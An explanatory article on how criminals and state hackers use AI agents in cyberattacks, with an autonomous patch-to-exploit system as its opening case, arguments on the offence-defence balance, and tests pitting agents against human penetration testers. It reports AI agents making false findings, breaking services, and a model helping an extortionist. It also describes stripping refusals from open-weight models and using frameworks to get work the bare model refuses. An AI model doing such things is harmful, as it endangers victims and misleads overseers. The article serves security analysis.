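# Malicious use of AI agents, and how attackers' capabilities compare with those of legitimate developers

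## What attackers' AI agents are and what they are compared with

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal it has been given, planning and acting over many steps without needing an instruction for each one. Companies sell agents that write software, answer customers and look for security flaws. Criminals and state hackers use agents too, mostly for parts of a cyberattack and in a few reported cases for nearly all of one. People disagree about whether these attackers get more out of the technology than those who build and sell it lawfully, partly because they mean different things by an "AI-run attack" or a "more capable" agent.

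In a case from November 2026, Google's threat analysts found a server that an attacker had left exposed. It held a system they named exploit_agent, which monitored popular web software for security fixes. When a fix came out, several cooperating agents compared the old code with the new, inferred which flaw the fix had closed, wrote an attack on that flaw and launched it, without anyone approving the steps. The server also held data from victims, which pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. The primary account is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The analysts believe this was the first cyberattack that AI ran from end to end, according to Otto (2026) in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had broken into, as Matthews (2026)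 notes in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*.

### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own answers a query in one pass, while an agent works in a loop of gathering information, choosing an action, carrying it out, reading the result and adjusting. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which reviews 274 papers, identifies this loop as the main difference and lists what else a model needs to work this way.

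The model does the agent's reasoning. Attackers can rent a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, from the company that runs it. They are then subject to that company's safeguards, which include the training, filters, monitoring and account checks it uses to limit harmful use. Attackers can also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, and run and alter it on their own hardware, where no provider sees what they do. The operator of exploit_agent combined frontier models with locally hosted ones.

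Tools let the model take actions such as running a program, opening a web page or logging in to another machine. Memory stores what the agent has learned, both within a job and between jobs. CyberInsider described an attacker's platform, "Recon", whose folders held instruction files, a knowledge file and a memory component. Recon later appeared as a working dashboard that could sort and check more than 23,800 stolen passwords and access keys.

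The agent framework, which researchers also call a scaffold, is the software that controls when the model runs, which tools it may use and when it stops. It may also divide the work among several agents, typically with one planning and others executing. A framework can be simple. In a campaign that Google's analysts described in September 2026, the attacker built one from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions, as SiliconANGLE reported. The attacker used it to collect login details from a large number of victims in under six hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*.

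The last element is the human operator, who chooses the goal, pays for the computing and steps in when the agent gets stuck. Even exploit_agent had an operator at the start. Its configuration file contained a note in Russian for whoever was setting it up.

Attackers automated their work long before language models. According to *LLM agents security duality*, a 2026 survey, older attack software mostly ran through a fixed sequence, and a person had to rewrite the rules when circumstances changed, whereas an LLM agent revises its plan as results come in.

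### How an intrusion runs

Security specialists describe an attack as a chain of stages, as does the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to write. In plain words, the stages are as follows.

**Finding targets.** The attacker draws up a list of organisations and learns what software they run and where it might be weak.

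An attacker can often get into a system with just a stolen password or a deceptive email. Otherwise, the attacker needs a vulnerability and an exploit. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its setup that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, and an exploit is code or a procedure that uses the flaw.

The first machine attackers break into is rarely the one they want, so they move through the network. They look for other machines, collect more passwords, gain wider permissions and prepare a way back in.

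**Taking data.** The attacker picks out what is valuable and copies it to a machine elsewhere.

At the extortion or sale stage, criminals demand money to unlock systems or keep the stolen data private, or they sell the data. A spy service keeps it. AI has been used at this stage too. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Adkins, Evron and Schneier, 2025) describes a case in which Claude, Anthropic's model, helped an extortionist choose which data to steal, set the ransom and write the threats.

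Much of the recent evidence concerns the second stage, particularly the timing of patches. A patch is a software maker's fix for a vulnerability. A zero-day is a flaw the maker doesn't know about, so no patch exists for it. The danger continues after a patch is released, because the patch protects only those who have installed it and reveals to everyone else where the flaw was. Google's analysts think attackers may find it more efficient to use language models on these known flaws than to hunt for zero-days, according to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*.

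In late August 2026, attackers exploited two zero-day flaws in print-management software from the Australian company PaperCut. Within a day of the flaws' disclosure, security researchers had produced working exploits with the help of language models. Four days after disclosure, a campaign began that hit hundreds of organisations. Investigators believe its operators also used language models to build their exploits.

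MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attackers' methods, sorts them into 14 tactics, which cover the same stages in more detail. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) points out that ATT&CK has no entry for an AI that links the stages and decides what to do next. Describing this behaviour requires a separate scale.

### How much the AI does by itself

| Role of the AI | What the AI does | What the person does |
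|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Answers questions, drafts text or code | Carries out every action |
| Assistant with assigned tasks | Completes a task, such as scanning a network | Chooses each task and decides what follows |
| Runs the operation | Plans and links the stages, acts on what it finds | Sets the targets and decides at a few critical points |
| No person involved | Goes from finding a flaw to breaking in | Builds and starts the system, then leaves it alone |

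State-backed groups that ask a model to analyse a published vulnerability use it as an adviser, which puts them in the first row of the table. The attacker who used CAIRN, an open-source framework of several agents, during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector belongs in the second row, because such frameworks have so far automated separate steps of live attacks. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which AI did 80–90% of the work, belongs in the third row, and exploit_agent belongs in the fourth.

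That last row was empty until recently. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported an end-to-end attack by AI in the real world, and Google's analysts had seen none as late as September. Yet in October 2025 Adkins and colleagues had described an attacker who used Claude "to automate the entire cyberattack process". These statements need not conflict, because an AI can take part in every stage of an attack while a person still directs it. Headlines about "fully automated" hacking often don't make clear whether a person directed the attack.

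Google's own announcement presents the same difficulty. Mancini (2026) reports in *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'* that the company's analysts put the threat at "Stage 5" on their own scale, a stage that still includes at least one human operator. Most likely, exploit_agent ran unattended once somebody had built it and switched it on, and "no person involved" should be taken to mean only that.

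Other authors divide the scale differently. Shahriar and colleagues use four levels, from recommendations only to end-to-end execution with little or no human intervention. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses five and notes that most of today's agents are not fully autonomous. Any single scale simplifies, because an agent can run for days with very narrow permissions or for minutes with very broad ones. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) therefore separates five dimensions, including task length, the range of possible actions and the authority people have delegated.

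The autonomy levels in Shahriar and colleagues' survey describe how much authority a system holds, not how strong it is. The same model can run a cautious assistant or an unsupervised attacker. For now, more autonomy can also make an attack easier to detect, because frameworks that run without restraint leave conspicuous traces.

### The people on each side

A threat actor is the person or group behind an attack. State services spy, and some also sabotage or steal on their government's behalf. Google reported that by November 2025 hackers working for North Korea, Iran and China were misusing its Gemini model at all stages of their operations. Criminal groups want money, and they can buy much of what they need. The same report described a maturing underground market in AI tools for creating deceptive emails and malicious software and for finding vulnerabilities. Hacktivists attack for a political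 cause and usually want attention. Lone individuals may have any of these motives, and their own skill used to limit what they could do.

These groups have different reasons to hand work to an agent. Attackers with one carefully chosen target hesitate to entrust critical steps to something unpredictable, according to Google's *the evolving role of the red team*. That makes sense because a spy whose agent blunders may lose months of work, while a criminal who tries thousands of websites can tolerate failing at most of them. By September 2026, one China-linked espionage group had tried to design an agent that could study a target and reason about its next move, but had not got beyond attempts. Not every such group is reluctant. Google's November findings include another China-linked group working on an automated framework, probably for espionage. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland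 University of Technology quoted in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), expects well-resourced states to keep their edge in long, targeted operations, and sees AI lowering the price of specialist work for small criminal groups.

It is often hard to tell which kind of actor is behind an agent. Google has linked exploit_agent to Russian speakers based on comments in the code, but has not named a group or a state.

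Attackers are compared with legitimate developers, who include AI laboratories, product companies and authorised security teams. Laboratories such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train frontier models and test them for dangerous skills. Anthropic, for example, has studied the offensive abilities of its strongest model before offering it to the wider public. Product companies build agents on top of models. One of them, XBOW, reached first place in 2025 on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform through which outside researchers report flaws to companies, after submitting over 1,000 vulnerabilities in a few months. Authorised security teams work on systems with the owner's permission. Some carry out penetration tests, which are attacks made to find weaknesses, and others watch for real attacks and respond to them. Some large companies, such as Google, do all of this.

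Attackers and legitimate developers share many tools. CAIRN and PentAGI, for example, are open-source frameworks for penetration testing. Between late August and early October 2026, an attacker used a customised platform based on PentAGI to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia. The same scan would have been legitimate with the owners' permission. Comparing attackers with developers therefore largely means comparing people who use similar technology under different constraints.

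### Three meanings of "capability"

A claim that attackers have more capable AI than legitimate developers may be about the model, the agent built on it, or the results people achieve with it. Each needs its own evidence, because attackers can be ahead in one without being ahead in the others.

The laboratories start ahead because they have their newest models before anyone else. An attacker who rents a model gets what the provider sells, except for what the safeguards block. One who relies on open-weight models has to wait until those models gain the ability in question, a delay known as capability lag. This would change if an attacker stole a model or was a state with its own frontier laboratory. Most of the evidence comes from standard tests that put different models through the same tasks. Bengio and colleagues warn that most of these tests measure isolated skills, and that success at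 analysing source code does not reliably carry over to targets whose code the attacker cannot see. Scores can also be too high if the test questions were in a model's training data, or too low if the testers failed to draw out what the model can do.

An AI agent's capabilities depend heavily on the framework around the model. In the research that Shahriar and colleagues reviewed, the offensive power of many systems came from the framework, while the bare model often refused the same task. Guru and colleagues found a similar pattern among real attackers. The highest-risk actor in their data used 30 catalogued techniques. Dozens of medium-risk actors used about as many, but this one stood out for having built a system that chained them together. Experiments that vary the framework while keeping the model fixed can help show how much the framework contributes, as can attackers' own code when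 investigators obtain it. A laboratory's pre-release test results do not settle the question, because outsiders with their own frameworks have reportedly got more out of some models than those tests measured.

An attacker succeeds by breaking in, collecting a ransom or stealing a file, whereas a developer succeeds by finding and fixing a flaw or stopping an attack. Adkins and colleagues argue that an agent does not have to outdo a human expert at either task, as long as it excels in at least one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat group, says that attackers mostly still go after known, unfixed problems, but much faster and in greater numbers. An attacker with a second-rate model may therefore achieve a lot against targets that are slow to patch.

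AI companies' records of misuse, investigations of break-ins, and counts and surveys of attacks provide evidence about what attackers achieve. Ideally they would also show uplift, which is how much more an actor achieves with AI than the same actor would without it. They seldom do, because nobody observes the same attack without the AI, and a rise in reported attacks may come from better detection. exploit_agent used models that were also available to other people, and its framework did something that Google's analysts had not seen before in a real attack, but Google has not disclosed even how many break-ins resulted.

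## Arguments for and against an attacker's advantage

Since exploit_agent had no exclusive model, any advantage its operator had over a company building a lawful product must have come from elsewhere, such as a narrower job or rules the operator could ignore. Security researchers were arguing about advantages of this kind long before language models existed. They call this the offence-defence balance, a term from international relations for how hard it is to attack compared with defending. On land, the rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times the defender's forces. In computing, many people believe that attacking is easier, but *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) found no consensus. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gathered nine arguments for each side and asked how better AI would strengthen or weaken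 them, without favouring either side.

In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) expect frontier AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, though the balance may later shift toward defenders. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (June 2026) gives much the same forecast. The case for an attacker's advantage rests on several claims that people often conflate, and some of them hold only for certain kinds of attacker.

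### One success is enough

An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to close all of them. Guo and colleagues argue that a defender's AI therefore has to avoid both false alarms, which disrupt ordinary work, and missed attacks, any one of which may let the whole defence fail, while an attacker's AI only has to be right occasionally. Researchers still apply this argument to agents. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, contrasts an attacking agent that needs one case nobody foresaw with defenders who must secure every path a program can take.

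Lohn shows how a weaker attacking agent could beat a stronger defending one. Suppose the defender finds and closes a million openings, while the attacker finds only a thousand. The attacker can get in if any of its thousand is not among the defender's million. Even if the million made up 99.9% of all the openings there were to find, a thousand drawn at random would include, on average, one that the defender had missed.

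This argument depends heavily on the assumption that each side finds flaws at random. If the defender's stronger agent finds every flaw that the attacker's weaker one finds, the attacker has nothing left to exploit. Lohn leaves both possibilities open. Guo and colleagues hypothesize that chance may play a large part, because a model's output varies from run to run and two sides searching the same software may find different flaws. Attackers would then exploit one set of flaws while defenders repaired another, even if the defenders had spent more on the search.

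### Cheap failures and quick checks

Guo and colleagues think attackers can adopt AI while it is still unreliable, because when its mistakes make an attack fail, they can easily rerun or adjust the attack.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, develop this point most fully. Studying a program, building an exploit for it and testing the exploit used to take the same amount of skilled labour whether the exploit worked on ten victims or ten million. Attackers therefore concentrated on widely used software, and obscure or home-made systems had some protection because attacking them was unprofitable. If an agent does the work, attacking these systems becomes profitable too, even at a low success rate. Zhuo and colleagues specify that they have in mind a skilled criminal who is short of staff and wants the largest total profit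 from a large and varied population of victims, rather than someone who must get into one particular network.

Unreliable output can even be useful to an attacker. In *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first*, the security blogger bulutmf describes an attacker who asks a model for twenty versions of a deceptive message, throws away nineteen and edits the best one. A security team cannot work like that, because if a model invents a detail in an incident summary, investigators lose time chasing it, and after a few such errors they stop trusting the tool even when it is right. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the AI sometimes reported passwords that did not exist, but the operation continued.

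Retrying works best when success is easy to recognise. Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026) set two conditions for turning a task over to agents on an industrial scale. The agent must be able to search for solutions without human help, and it must have a fast, accurate and automatic way to check them. When both conditions are met, spending more on computing allows more searching. Heelan calls exploit development the ideal case. A program can test whether an exploit gives its user the intended access.

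Repairs are harder to check than attacks, because a good patch has to close the flaw, open no new one and leave everything else working, including old features that nobody wrote a test for. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* treats proving that a patch does all this as a central unsolved problem for automated defence. Reports of flaws are also hard to check. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how a model produces a plausible but false report in seconds, which an expert then spends hours or days reviewing. It also cites research on attackers who hide new flaws in patches they offer to overworked software maintainers. Those attacks cost about a thousandth of what defending against them cost, and automated defences caught only around 62% of the attempts.

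But a laboratory or security company looking for software flaws can use quick checking to run the same loop of search and test, and can do so openly. Heelan's conditions favour finding flaws over fixing them, whoever does the finding. They apply less well to an intrusion already under way, because an intruder has no automatic test for whether a guard has noticed something, whether a server is a decoy or whether a stolen file is worth anything.

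### Scale against reliability

Guo and colleagues argue that attackers want scale from automation, while defenders want reliability, which is harder to get from current AI. An attack that fails against one system may work against another, and criminals have long targeted thousands or millions of machines at once, as they did with the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices. Defenders' staff cannot always tell why a model has flagged a program as malicious, or predict when the model will be wrong.

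The difference is clearest in patching. A hospital cannot install a fix immediately, because it may clash with other software that patients depend on. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospital systems to deploy a fix. This caution is justified. Lohn gives the example of a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, which grounded airlines and stopped work in many other businesses. The National Academies expect the gap to widen for a time. AI can reduce the steps an attacker needs to find targets and flaws, but defenders need several teams to check alerts, coordinate a response and roll out patches, and this work goes wrong when rushed.

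Any company that sells an agent faces the same demand for reliability, even if its product has nothing to do with security. The public is also less forgiving of machines than of people. bulutmf writes that when an analyst disconnects the wrong computer, colleagues hold a review, but when an agent makes the same mistake, they usually switch the agent off.

Research prototypes seem to follow this pattern. Shahriar and colleagues found that offensive agents were moving towards full autonomy faster than defensive ones, with less human oversight. However, many of the offensive systems ran in sandboxes, which are closed test environments where mistakes harm nobody. Part of the difference may come from where researchers tested the agents, and that part is weak evidence of how much freedom a criminal would risk giving an agent on a live network.

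### Rules that bind one side

A lawful developer is accountable to customers and courts for what its agents do. It needs a legal basis for handling personal data, and large customers will not buy its product until their procurement and security departments have approved it. Criminals can ignore these requirements. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) lists usability, availability, regulation and running costs among the constraints on defenders that attackers do not share. Bengio and colleagues add in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that no standard method exists for assuring the quality of AI tools, which makes it hard for operators of critical services, who most need reliable defences, to adopt them. Attackers can use the same tools without any assurance.

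Lohn gives more everyday examples, such as slow hiring, slow purchasing, and the need to ask permission before wiping an infected laptop. An intruder can load an AI tool onto a classified network without the paperwork that the network's owners would need to complete for a defensive one. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* describes the resulting delay as a window of opportunity for attackers that lasts as long as security departments put compliance ahead of practical protection.

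Organisations can avoid some of these delays. Lohn points out that they can approve new versions of a product in advance, or let their security staff act first and explain later. Attackers also have constraints. Western states' hackers work under legal review, and criminals sheltered by a foreign government have to avoid embarrassing it. That restraint has limits, and in 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks spread indiscriminately around the world. On balance, though, rules constrain legitimate organisations more than attackers, and better models will not remove those rules.

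### What an attempt has to earn

Guo and colleagues put the economics into a short model. An attacker spends c on an attempt, gains v if it works, and succeeds with probability p. The expected profit is p·v − c, so an attack pays when p is greater than c/v. The model leaves out what happens to an attacker who gets caught. Let q be the chance of detection on each attempt and d the loss that detection brings. The expected profit is then p·v − c − q·d, and an attack pays when

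p > (c + q·d) / v

The numbers in the following table are invented, and serve only to show how the formula behaves.

| Invented case | Cost per attempt (c) | Gain from success (v) | Chance of detection (q) | Loss if detected (d) | Success rate needed (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass crime, detection costs nothing | $2 | $5,000 | any | $0 | 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500 |
| Mass crime, rare but costly detection | $2 | $5,000 | 0.01% | $500,000 | about 1%, or 1 in 96 |
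| Mass crime, more frequent detection | $2 | $5,000 | 1% | $500,000 | over 100%, so it never pays |
| Spy with a careless agent | $2 | $2 million | 30% | $5 million | 75% |
| Spy with a careful human team | $100,000 | $2 million | 5% | $5 million | 17.5% |

The argument from cheap failures holds completely in the top row. A criminal whose agent fails 2,499 times out of 2,500 breaks even on average. About 37% of the time, 2,500 attempts at those odds produce no success, but the criminal has then lost only $5,000 and can continue. Much opportunistic crime fits this pattern. An attacker whose attempt is blocked usually loses an internet address or a throwaway account, and police in another country seldom follow it up.

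This result is sensitive to even a small risk of detection. One detection in 10,000 attempts, if it leads to an arrest or the seizure of the attacker's servers, raises the necessary success rate 26-fold. At one detection in 100 attempts, the expected loss per attempt is $5,000, which equals the entire gain from a successful attack, so the attacker can't make a profit at any success rate.

The price of an attempt hardly matters to the spy. The careless agent is 50,000 times cheaper than the human team, but it has to succeed more than four times as often to be the better choice, because being noticed does the spy so much harm. A clumsy failure also makes the next attempt less likely to succeed, because the target's staff look harder for intruders and change passwords. Cheap agents would change this calculation only if they could also avoid notice, which unrestrained agents cannot yet do reliably.

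The same arithmetic applies to lawful products. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company's agent earns $50 for each right action and loses $5,000 for each wrong one. It must be right about 99% of the time to break even, and at 98% the company loses an average of $51 per action. The criminal in the top row makes an average of $98 per attempt with an agent that succeeds only 2% of the time. A model can therefore be good enough for crime well before it is good enough to sell, without the criminal improving it.

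The company can reduce the harm from its mistakes. A review step that catches nine in ten wrong actions before they do harm would lower the necessary accuracy to about 91%, ignoring the cost of the review. bulutmf in effect recommends this approach to defenders, advising them to let the model propose freely but to set firm limits on what it may carry out and make its actions reversible. Legitimate developers can use unreliable models too, provided they build more safeguards around them.

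Guo and colleagues extend their model by letting the success rate of attacks depend on what both sides spend. They expect that, early on, an extra dollar spent on attack will raise the rate by more than an extra dollar spent on defence lowers it. If both sides then spend more, attacks succeed more often, and some defenders may conclude that protection is no longer worth the money. They infer this difference from the asymmetries above and have not measured it. Their condition for when defenders give up also relies on the assumption that an undefended system is certain to lose everything, which overstates the danger to the many systems that are never attacked.

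### What a failed attempt gives away

Lohn accepts that one success is often enough but asks what counts as a success. A single campaign usually has to get past every defence in its way. The attacker must reach a machine without setting off the firewall, install software without alerting the antivirus program, and send data out without attracting attention. If a campaign has five such steps and each succeeds four times in five, the whole campaign succeeds about a third of the time. There are exceptions, such as Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read other people's private information directly from websites, with few defences in between. Attackers can also improve their chances by trying more targets. Somebody who runs the five-step campaign against ten separate organisations will get into at least one about 98% of the time.

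A failed attack can also help defenders, because an attempt that sets off an alarm may reveal the attacker's methods, tools and servers. Security companies quickly pass such discoveries on to all their customers, often automatically. An attacker who makes more attempts gives defenders more chances to detect them and trace them to their source. Attackers who share tricks with each other also risk revealing them to defenders, who read the same forums.

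An attacker's time requirements can shift the advantage to the defender. Some attackers need to succeed before a deadline, such as a military operation or the end of a negotiation, and a defender who delays them past it has won. A spy who wants to stay inside a network for years may have to get back in each time the owner removes them, while the owner needs to succeed only once.

How much a warning helps depends on whether anybody acts on it. Lohn notes that hardware flaws can be difficult to patch, so an attacker loses less by revealing them. Guo and colleagues make a similar point about old systems that nobody will update. Zhuo and colleagues expect agents to vary their methods a good deal, which would make one victim's experience less useful to the next. Lohn's reply is therefore strongest for well-run organisations that share information and weakest for the neglected systems that opportunistic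 criminals prefer.

### What defenders have that attackers lack

Defenders control the systems they protect, so they can read the source code of their own software, record what happens on their machines and decide how their network is laid out. Attackers can partly make up for this by patient study. Rob Joyce, who then led the US National Security Agency's hacking team, said in 2016 that his people put in the time to know a network better than those who had designed it. But for most attackers this takes effort that the owner doesn't need to make.

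Lohn explains that computing power also favours the defender during an intrusion. A company can connect a large model to its network and use it to examine a gigabyte of software for flaws. An intruder who tried to do this on the victim's machines, or to copy the software elsewhere, would risk discovery. Attackers inside a network may have to use smaller models, or send very little of what they find to a larger model outside it.

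That restriction does not apply to work done outside the victim's systems. For example, exploit_agent studied patches on its operator's own server, where no victim could observe it. Attackers and defenders have equal access to open-source code, so the defender's only advantages there are more computing power and an earlier start.

Some defenders get early access to capable models. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations, including Amazon, access to its Claude Mythos model because it can find and exploit flaws in major operating systems, the United States Cybersecurity Magazine (2026) reported. Guo and colleagues list such priority access as one reason defenders may eventually gain the advantage. They also expect AI to help prove mathematically that some programs are free of whole classes of flaw, which would leave even a brilliant attacker less to exploit.

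AI's benefits for defenders reach large organisations first. Security vendors hold records from thousands of customers' networks, which the Irregular Warfare Initiative regards as a key advantage in training defensive models. A small organisation such as a dentist's office has neither these records nor staff to study them. Guo and colleagues expect small organisations to gain little from AI in the short term. Lohn thinks they might later become harder to attack than large ones if expert-level AI became cheap and widely available, because they have fewer systems to protect. A model with safeguards against helping attackers may also refuse to help defenders, as happened to security staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models.

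When both sides use similar agents under the same conditions, attackers have no obvious advantage. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports near-parity in a contest where defenders had to keep their services running.

### What a narrow goal can and cannot supply

A criminal can design an agent for one purpose and ignore the other requirements of a commercial product. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue that harmful uses of AI are often easier to build because exploiting an existing weakness takes less planning and coordination than protecting everything.

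This saves work on the agent, but it does not produce a better model. The ability to plan, write code and understand unfamiliar systems comes from training on a scale that few organisations can afford. Zhuo and colleagues note that attackers can cheaply retrain an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Such retraining doesn't make the model more capable, and a legitimate security team can download the same open-weight model on the same day.

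Criminals find it hard to assemble the people and equipment for large operations. Guo and colleagues observe that large organisations typically have far more computing resources and security expertise than individual attackers. A legitimate laboratory can advertise jobs, sign contracts and sue a supplier who cheats, while a criminal group has to hide from the police and can't be sure that a new partner isn't an informer. Lohn argues that hackers for hire must be easy for customers to find, which makes them easier for investigators to find too. The lawful market for security products is far larger, and competition in it drives rapid improvement.

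Attackers can also use some of that improvement. Guo and colleagues list defensive abilities that help both sides, which they call equivalence classes. Attackers already borrow penetration-testing tools. Software that finds flaws for repair also finds them for exploitation, and a model that writes good patches can write good malicious code. Criminals who reuse such tools avoid most of the development costs, but they depend on others to develop new capabilities first, unless they combine the borrowed parts in a way that the original developers had no reason to try.

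States do not fit this description. Lohn suggests that a government with secret data and specialised tools might keep a lead in AI for hacking without leading in AI generally. Some tasks also don't require the best model. A fast, mediocre model may beat a clever, slow one when speed decides the outcome, and a cheap model may beat both when volume does. A criminal could therefore plausibly use a worse model than a legitimate developer and still get better results, but the arguments about goals and rules give no reason to think that criminals have better models.

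### Predictions that evidence could test

If attackers use agents because failed attempts do them little harm, then attacks that agents run from start to finish should occur mostly in high-volume crime against poorly maintained systems. Spies would use agents for work the target can't see, such as studying code, but have people direct movement through the target's network. Finding many quiet, long-lasting intrusions run by agents would be strong evidence against this explanation. Failing to find them would be weaker evidence for it, because a careful spy is much harder to detect than a noisy criminal campaign.

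Researchers could test whether attackers and defenders find different flaws by having separate groups of agents search the same software and measuring how much their findings overlap. A large overlap would favour whoever searches first and most thoroughly, usually the software's owner. If the overlap were small, attackers with modest resources would keep finding flaws however much the owner spent.

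If Lohn is right that failures warn defenders, an agent framework should become less effective with repeated use, at least against organisations that share information. If a framework kept working for months after its discovery against targets that knew about it, that would suggest that agents can change their methods faster than warnings spread.

If the claim about narrow goals is right, attackers' models should score below the laboratories' best on standard tests at any given date, or be the same models obtained through ordinary accounts. Attackers' agent frameworks could still get more out of a given model than lawful products do. If a criminal group or a state were found using a model of its own that surpassed the laboratories', the usual view that attackers do not have better models would be wrong.

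The forecast of a temporary advantage depends on how soon after a patch's release attackers first exploit the flaw it fixes, and how soon most users install the patch. In the near term, the time to attack should fall faster than the time to install. If defenders later catch up, as the National Academies think possible with sustained investment and coordination, installation times should fall too, and new flaws in well-maintained software should become rarer and more expensive to find. The National Academies also warn that there is not yet a widely accepted framework for tracking what AI can do in this field, so researchers may see these delays change well before they agree on whether attackers or defenders are ahead.

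## Controlled tests of AI agents in attack and defence

Real attacks are hard to use to check these predictions because outsiders rarely see failed attempts. In a controlled test, researchers choose the target, model and time limit, and record everything the agents do.

### Agents against professional testers

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) reports a test in which ten professionals and several AI agents searched the same live network for vulnerabilities, a university computer science department's network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and an ordinary student account, and agreed to work for at least ten hours. The agents included ARTEMIS, a framework built by the researchers. In ARTEMIS, a supervising agent hands tasks to any number of helpers, and a separate component checks each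 finding before submission. Participants earned points according to how serious a vulnerability was and how hard it was to find and exploit.

| Place (of 15) | Participant | Reports | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
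| 11 | Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, a research framework, with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second, beating nine of the ten professionals. Its rank does not depend much on the scoring rule, since it would also have come second on seriousness alone and third on difficulty alone. The professional who won had studied the network from outside before the test began, which may have helped.

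The version of ARTEMIS that came second in the study cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional at $60. The version that came seventh cost $18 an hour, the figure people often quote, and still outscored half of the professionals. Both ARTEMIS figures cover only the use of the models and leave out the researcher who watched every run, ready to stop it.

GPT-5 finished seventh, eleventh or last depending on the framework around it. The framework made little difference on Cybench, a standard set of self-contained security puzzles, where GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the tasks inside ARTEMIS and 45.9% without it. Lin and colleagues attribute that gap to chance. They think the framework helps a model plan and keep going on a large, untidy target, but adds no knowledge of security. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes, while ARTEMIS worked for two full days, of which the researchers scored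 the first ten hours. Lin and colleagues published ARTEMIS's code, arguing that defenders need such tools and that the extra risk is small.

The agents made more false reports than the professionals. Eight of the ten professionals made none, while the better version of ARTEMIS made two among its 11 reports, and the cheaper version made five. In one case ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the server had only sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once.

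ARTEMIS generally had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the professionals found a serious flaw in a Windows machine that they reached through an on-screen control panel. ARTEMIS missed it and reported some minor faults in the control panel. Working in text helped ARTEMIS with an old server whose encryption was so outdated that modern browsers refused to open its page. The professionals gave up on that server, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in. When the researchers later gave hints about four flaws that ARTEMIS had missed, it found each of them at least once. It had mostly failed to recognise the flaws, and could exploit them once it knew where to look.

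Lohn's argument about a weaker attacker depends on whether two parties searching the same system find the same flaws, and the study offers some evidence on this. The ten professionals made 69 valid reports covering 49 different vulnerabilities. Most of them found the same two, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. The overlap was small, though the professionals had only ten hours to search a very large network, and agents that share a model may overlap more.

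Each version of ARTEMIS ran once, and the sample was too small for a statistical test. Penetration tests usually last a week or two, so a person's slower, deeper work counted for less here than it normally would. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and allowed actions they would otherwise have blocked.

### Attackers against defenders

The participants in that study only attacked. In October 2025, *Cybersecurity AI* reported a contest in which agents attacked and defended, designed to test the claim that AI favours attackers. Two teams received identical, vulnerable Linux machines. On each team, one agent defended the team's machine while another tried to break into the opponent's. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The 23 matches, each 15 minutes long, produced 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence.

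The result depends on what counts as a successful defence. The table's last column gives the probability of seeing a gap at least this large between the success rates of attack and defence if both were equally likely to succeed. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when that probability is below 5%.

| Outcome | Out of 46 | Rate | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
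| The attacker gained initial access | 13 | 28.3% | (basis of comparison) |
| The defender fixed at least one vulnerability | 25 | 54.3% | 2% |
| It also kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% | 81% |
| It also kept every intruder out | 7 | 15.2% | 21% |

The attackers' figure is the same throughout, and only the standard for defenders rises. By the loosest standard, defenders did almost twice as well as attackers. But in 14 of the 25 cases where a defending agent fixed something, its machine did not stay fully available. The agents often changed settings that had nothing to do with the flaw, such as those for remote login. Guo and colleagues had predicted this kind of difficulty when they argued that defenders need reliability. Reliability also decided eight of the 11 matches that had a winner, with the win going to the team that had kept its services running better. Successful attacks decided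 the other three.

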